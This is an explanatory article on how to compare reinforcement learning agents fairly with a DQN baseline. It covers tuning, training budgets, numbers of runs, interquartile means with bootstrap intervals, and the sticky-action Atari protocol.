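Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) argue in *JAXbounce* that the usual control benchmarks don't directly test what active inference is meant to do well, such as planning under uncertainty. In their Pong-like game, an agent moves a bat to catch a falling ball. The agent receives either four numbers or an image, and researchers can add noise to either.

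Kaul and colleagues compare active inference with a simple controller that calculates where the ball will land and moves the bat there. When the observations are accurate, this calculation is almost exact, so the controller is hard to beat. The active inference agents start with the rules for how the ball and bat move, and the one that receives images uses a pretrained encoder. The comparison therefore measures how well an agent handles noise, but not how quickly it would learn the game from experience, as DQN has to.

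## What a fair comparison with DQN requires

Researchers who use DQN as a baseline have to choose a version, tune it, and decide how to test it. Any of these choices can change the scores as much as a new algorithm does. Chance also affects the comparison, because most studies train only a handful of agents per game.

### Choices that can decide the result

The 2015 agent used the RMSProp optimiser, while many later versions use Adam. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared both versions with C51, the agent that introduced Rainbow's distributional output. Over 55 Atari games, the range of plausible scores for DQN with Adam overlapped considerably with C51's, even though C51 had a reputation for being substantially better than DQN.

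Tuning can matter even more. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compared a simple Q-learning agent on lunar lander with a DQN whose default settings came from another task. The simple agent looked much better, but retuning DQN for lunar lander improved it so much that the first comparison was plainly misleading. They call the underlying problem the "designer's curse": researchers spend months tuning their own agent and far less time on the baseline. The best-known case on Atari is the retuned Rainbow that caught up with SimPLe.

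Copying published settings doesn't ensure a fair comparison. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained two agents, data-efficient Rainbow and a variant of DQN, about 108,000 times while varying 12 kinds of setting. The best settings were often similar for both agents. However, the settings that worked best after 100,000 steps mostly weren't the best after 40 million frames, and the best batch size for one game could be the worst for another. Borrowing settings from a related agent is therefore safer than borrowing them from a different game or amount of training.

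Patterson and colleagues recommend trying at least the same number of hyperparameter combinations for each agent. If one agent has a single hyperparameter with six candidate values, an agent with two hyperparameters should get six combinations, not 36. They would rather give the baseline a small advantage than risk overclaiming.

The result of a comparison can depend on how much data the agents train on. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) compared DQN with the linear learner that Liang and colleagues had built from hand-designed features. DQN was ahead in fewer than 20% of the games after 10 million frames, but the two performed about equally well after 100 million.

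Budgets are also easy to misstate. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, writes that 200 million frames is about 38 hours of play, but it is about 38 days. Obando-Ceron and colleagues equate the same number of frames with 500,000 agent steps instead of 50 million.

Pre-training data should count towards the budget too. Van Hoeffelen and Lanillos pre-trained their agent's image encoder on 10,000 steps of human driving, which would be a tenth of the budget on Atari 100k and the whole budget on Gameworld 10k. Researchers can add such steps to the agent's total or give DQN the same recordings.

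Several other choices concern what the agent sees and does. Castro varied them for DQN, with five runs per setting, and found that each could have a large effect:

- **Frames.** Castro changed how many frames the agent skips and how many it stacks. Stacks of three or five had also worked for Mnih and colleagues, so the effect probably depends on the game and on the size of the change.
- **Actions.** Most software libraries offer only the actions that do something in a given game. In Phoenix this leaves 8 of the 18.
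- **Lives.** Some libraries end a training episode when the player loses a life. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 do this by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium don't, so two researchers who both run "DQN with default settings" may be training on different tasks.

Image size probably matters as well, though the gains from better image processing that van Hoeffelen and Lanillos mention may have other causes.

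BBF scores higher with more updates per step, which suggests that extra computation can also raise a score. If two agents have very different networks, Patterson and colleagues suggest keeping one network fixed and testing the other at several sizes.

The choice of games can affect which agent ranks higher. When Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games, their order sometimes changed.

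### What 100 test episodes can show

In the car racing test, DQN scored 515 ± 162 and active inference 494 ± 241. Suppose the spreads are standard deviations over the 100 test episodes. The standard error of each average is then the spread divided by √100, or 16.2 and 24.1, and the standard error of the difference is:

$$\sqrt{16.2^2 + 24.1^2} = 29.0$$

The difference of 21 points is 0.7 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about −36 to 78, so the test doesn't establish which of the two trained agents drives better. It would take about 765 episodes per agent for a gap of 21 to equal two standard errors.

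More episodes would measure one trained network more precisely, but they would still reveal little about the two algorithms, because training again from different random weights might produce a much better or worse driver. Patterson and colleagues compare a trained agent to a single rat and an algorithm to a subspecies. Timing one rat in a maze a hundred times doesn't show how fast the subspecies is.

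If the active inference agent's six successful runs each scored 494 and its four failed runs each scored 0, the average over all ten would have a standard error of 81, more than three times the 24.1 calculated from the episodes of a single agent.

An average that leaves out failed runs measures the score an agent gets if it learns. This can be useful to know, but it doesn't show how well the algorithm works. An algorithm that succeeds once in ten attempts would get the same average as one that always succeeds, provided its successes are equally good.

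DQN also has rare failures. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs did very badly on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. At that rate, a set of ten runs has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including no such failure, which makes DQN look better and more reliable than it is. They found that about 30 runs were enough for an accurate average. They saw similar failures in nearly every environment they tested, including lunar lander, where some agents flew away.

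### How few runs mislead on Atari 100k

Agarwal and colleagues measured this problem by training each of five agents, all designed to learn from little data, 100 times on every game in Atari 100k. They then drew smaller sets of runs at random and treated each set as a separate study. Most published results on this benchmark used three or five runs per game, and researchers usually compared the median score across games.

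These medians varied widely between sets. Detecting that one agent was 25% better than another took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. Even with 100 runs each, two medians for the same agent could differ by 20%. Small samples also bias the median. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over the DQN variant.

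How researchers pick the final score can matter more than the algorithm. CURL, one of the five agents, appeared to beat data-efficient Rainbow, but its published score came from taking a maximum over several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored data-efficient Rainbow the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result. The 2015 DQN scores have a similar bias because they come from the weights that tested best during training.

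### The interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the normalised scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose an agent has two runs on each of four games:

| Game | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| D | 8 | 12 |

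The mean is 2.91, far above every score outside game D. The interquartile mean drops both scores from A and both from D, leaving (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.2)/4 = 0.75. Doubling the scores in D would raise the mean to 5.41 but leave the interquartile mean unchanged. The median, 0.7, is just as robust here, but it depends on only the middle one or two scores, so it needs more runs to give a steady result.

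A bootstrap interval shows how much such a figure might change with new runs. (This is unrelated to bootstrapping in Q-learning.) For each game, the program draws two scores at random from the two it has, and it may draw the same one twice. One draw might give 0.4 and 0.4 for game B and leave the scores in C unchanged, so the interquartile mean would be 0.7. The program repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results, here 0.6 to 0.9.

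Two runs per game are too few to trust this interval. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from three runs were too narrow, while those from ten were about right.

The choice of average can change the ranking even when the scores stay the same. These figures, where 1 is human level, come from *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), which still includes DQN among its baselines on 56 Atari games:

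| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9.49 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| PPO | 4.47 | 1.73 | 1.90 |

DQN's mean score is more than twice PPO's, but their interquartile means are equal. A few games with very high scores account for the gap in the means, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also reports the interquartile mean.

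On a single task, the interquartile mean can hide the failures that matter most. If DQN fails in 5% of its runs on PuddleWorld, the interquartile mean usually excludes every failure because it drops the lowest quarter of runs. Patterson and colleagues therefore consider the interquartile mean most useful for averaging over many games, where the extremes come mostly from games that are very easy or almost impossible.

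### Sticky actions and the revised Atari protocol

An Atari game on the emulator always starts in the same state and responds to the same moves in the same way, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. To demonstrate this, Machado and colleagues used a program called the Brute, which repeats the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a variation. The random starts in DQN's 2015 tests don't prevent memorisation, because the game is still predictable once it has begun.

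Their remedy is sticky actions. On every frame, the emulator ignores the agent's new action with a probability of 0.25 and repeats the previous one. This delays a new action by a third of a frame on average, but it is enough to throw a memorised sequence off course. The table shows scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
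| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores fell sharply while DQN's hardly changed, so DQN had not simply memorised its moves. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes the software library of that name, found that sticky actions usually lower the scores of both DQN and Rainbow but leave Rainbow ahead.

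Machado and colleagues also revised the rest of the protocol. The agent always has all 18 actions and gets no signal when it loses a life. Its score is the average of the last 100 training episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, so an agent whose policy collapses late in training gets a low final score. They trained DQN five times on each of 60 games instead of once. The table compares the two sets of scores, with the standard deviation between runs and percentages calculated from the 2015 human and random scores:

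| Game | DQN, 2015 | DQN, revised protocol | Normalised, 2015 | Normalised, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 401.2 | 35.1 ± 22.6 | 1,327% | 111% |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 824 ± 335 | 122% | 45% |
| Q*bert | 10,596 | 9,876 ± 1,385 | 78% | 73% |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 1,486 ± 741 | 26% | 7% |
| Private Eye | 1,788 | 3,968 ± 5,541 | 2.5% | 5.7% |

Sticky actions can't explain most of the drop in Seaquest or Space Invaders, since they made no difference there after 50 million frames. Other changes probably matter more, such as scoring the latest policy instead of the best one. In Breakout, DQN averaged 75 after 50 million frames and then got worse. An agent that scores 200 in Breakout under the revised protocol has therefore done far better than DQN, even though its score is below the published 401.

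### The case for and against plain DQN

One reason to keep DQN as a baseline is that researchers know it well. Its network is small, its algorithm has few parts, and its typical failures are familiar. Patterson and colleagues recommend including some baselines, such as random play or a much simpler learner, just to give readers a sense of scale. DQN suits this purpose. The comparison can also take little compute on Atari, because researchers can train their own agent for 10 million frames under the revised protocol and compare it with DQN's published scores.

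The main argument against using DQN as a baseline is that it lacks the improvements made since 2015, so beating it may be weak evidence for a new idea. DQN is also less of a common reference than it appears, because its optimiser, settings and test rules vary so much between papers. Rerunning it in full takes a lot of computation, which Agarwal and colleagues estimate at over 1,000 days on one graphics processor for five runs on each of more than 50 games.

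Plain DQN is therefore more useful alongside other baselines than alone. Comparing the new agent with a recent, well-tuned successor to DQN can show whether it improves on current methods, and comparing it with a copy that lacks its new component can show whether that component is responsible for the improvement. Patterson and colleagues also suggest testing on tasks where the baseline's designers reported good results, since they had a strong incentive to tune it well on those tasks.

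Castro recommends tuning agents on one set of games and comparing them on another, and reporting results for each game instead of relying on an overall average. It would also help to state the frame skip, action set, treatment of lives and length of training, since these can differ between papers.

Shared code could remove some of the remaining differences. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out that at least five recent world-model papers each use their own implementation of the same planning method, which makes it hard to tell a better idea from a better implementation. Their platform provides tested planners, baselines and environments, including Atari, and reproduces the published success rates of two earlier world models. Its baselines are mainly world models and agents that learn to reach a given goal, so researchers may still have to supply and tune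 DQN themselves.
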